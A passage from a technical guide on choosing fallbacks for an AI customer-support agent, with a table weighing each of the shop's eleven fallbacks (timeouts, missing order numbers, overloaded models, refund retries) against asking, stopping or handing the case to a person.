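The rule covers one answer at a time, so it leaves out the harm from a fault that stays hidden. Even a fallback that is worth using therefore needs an alert. Suppose the live database goes down and last night's copy of the orders is right 90 percent of the time. If 700 customers a day ask about orders, silently using the copy does 350 units of harm a day, compared with 700 for stopping. The copy is still the better choice, but an alert that gets the database repaired within an hour would avoid most of the 350.

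### The support agent's fallbacks

The table applies the rule to the 11 fallbacks in the shop's inventory, with the same penalties of 1 for stopping and 5 for an ordinary wrong answer.

| Current fallback | Better choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid JSON: two more tries, then an apology | Keep it | Retries are cheap, and the last step is a visible stop |
| Nonexistent tool: `web_search` | Return the error to the model with the four valid names | At 12 right answers in 30, a silent search costs 3 |
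| Missing order number: the first number in the message | Ask the customer | One question costs less than opening the wrong order |
| Unclear message: a general-help prompt | Ask what the customer needs | The general prompt has no access to orders |
| `get_order` times out: last night's copy | Try again; then use the copy with its date for addresses, and stop for refunds | Addresses rarely change overnight, but refunds often do |
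| No such order: an empty record | Ask the customer to check the number | An empty record can look like an order with no refund |
| `issue_refund` times out: a second attempt | Stop and pass the case to a person | The first attempt may have gone through |
| More than ten help pages: the first ten | Carry on, and tell the model how many pages matched | The best matches usually come first, and the model can narrow its search |
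| Main model overloaded: a cheaper model | Carry on for questions if its test scores are high enough; have a person approve refunds | A wrong reply is easier to correct than a wrong payment |
| `web_search` finds nothing: an answer from memory | Label general answers; stop for shop policies and orders | The model can define "business day" but can't know the state of an order |
| Turn limit reached: the best answer so far | Stop, and report what is still open | The agent never finished checking |

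The harness should apply these choices where it can, since a prompt instruction will work better for some models than others. For example, when the harness uses last night's copy, it can delete the refund fields before the model sees the record. The model can then confirm an address but has no old refund status to report.

The `issue_refund` row depends on the payment system. In the tests by Dip and colleagues, a harness that sent every call twice repeated bookings, payments and messages an average of 2.36 times per run. Some payment systems accept a unique ID with each request and ignore repeat requests with the same ID, which makes a second attempt safe. The shop could also queue the refund, as AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* recommends for writes when a database is down. The agent would then tell the customer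 that the shop has received the request but has not yet paid the refund.
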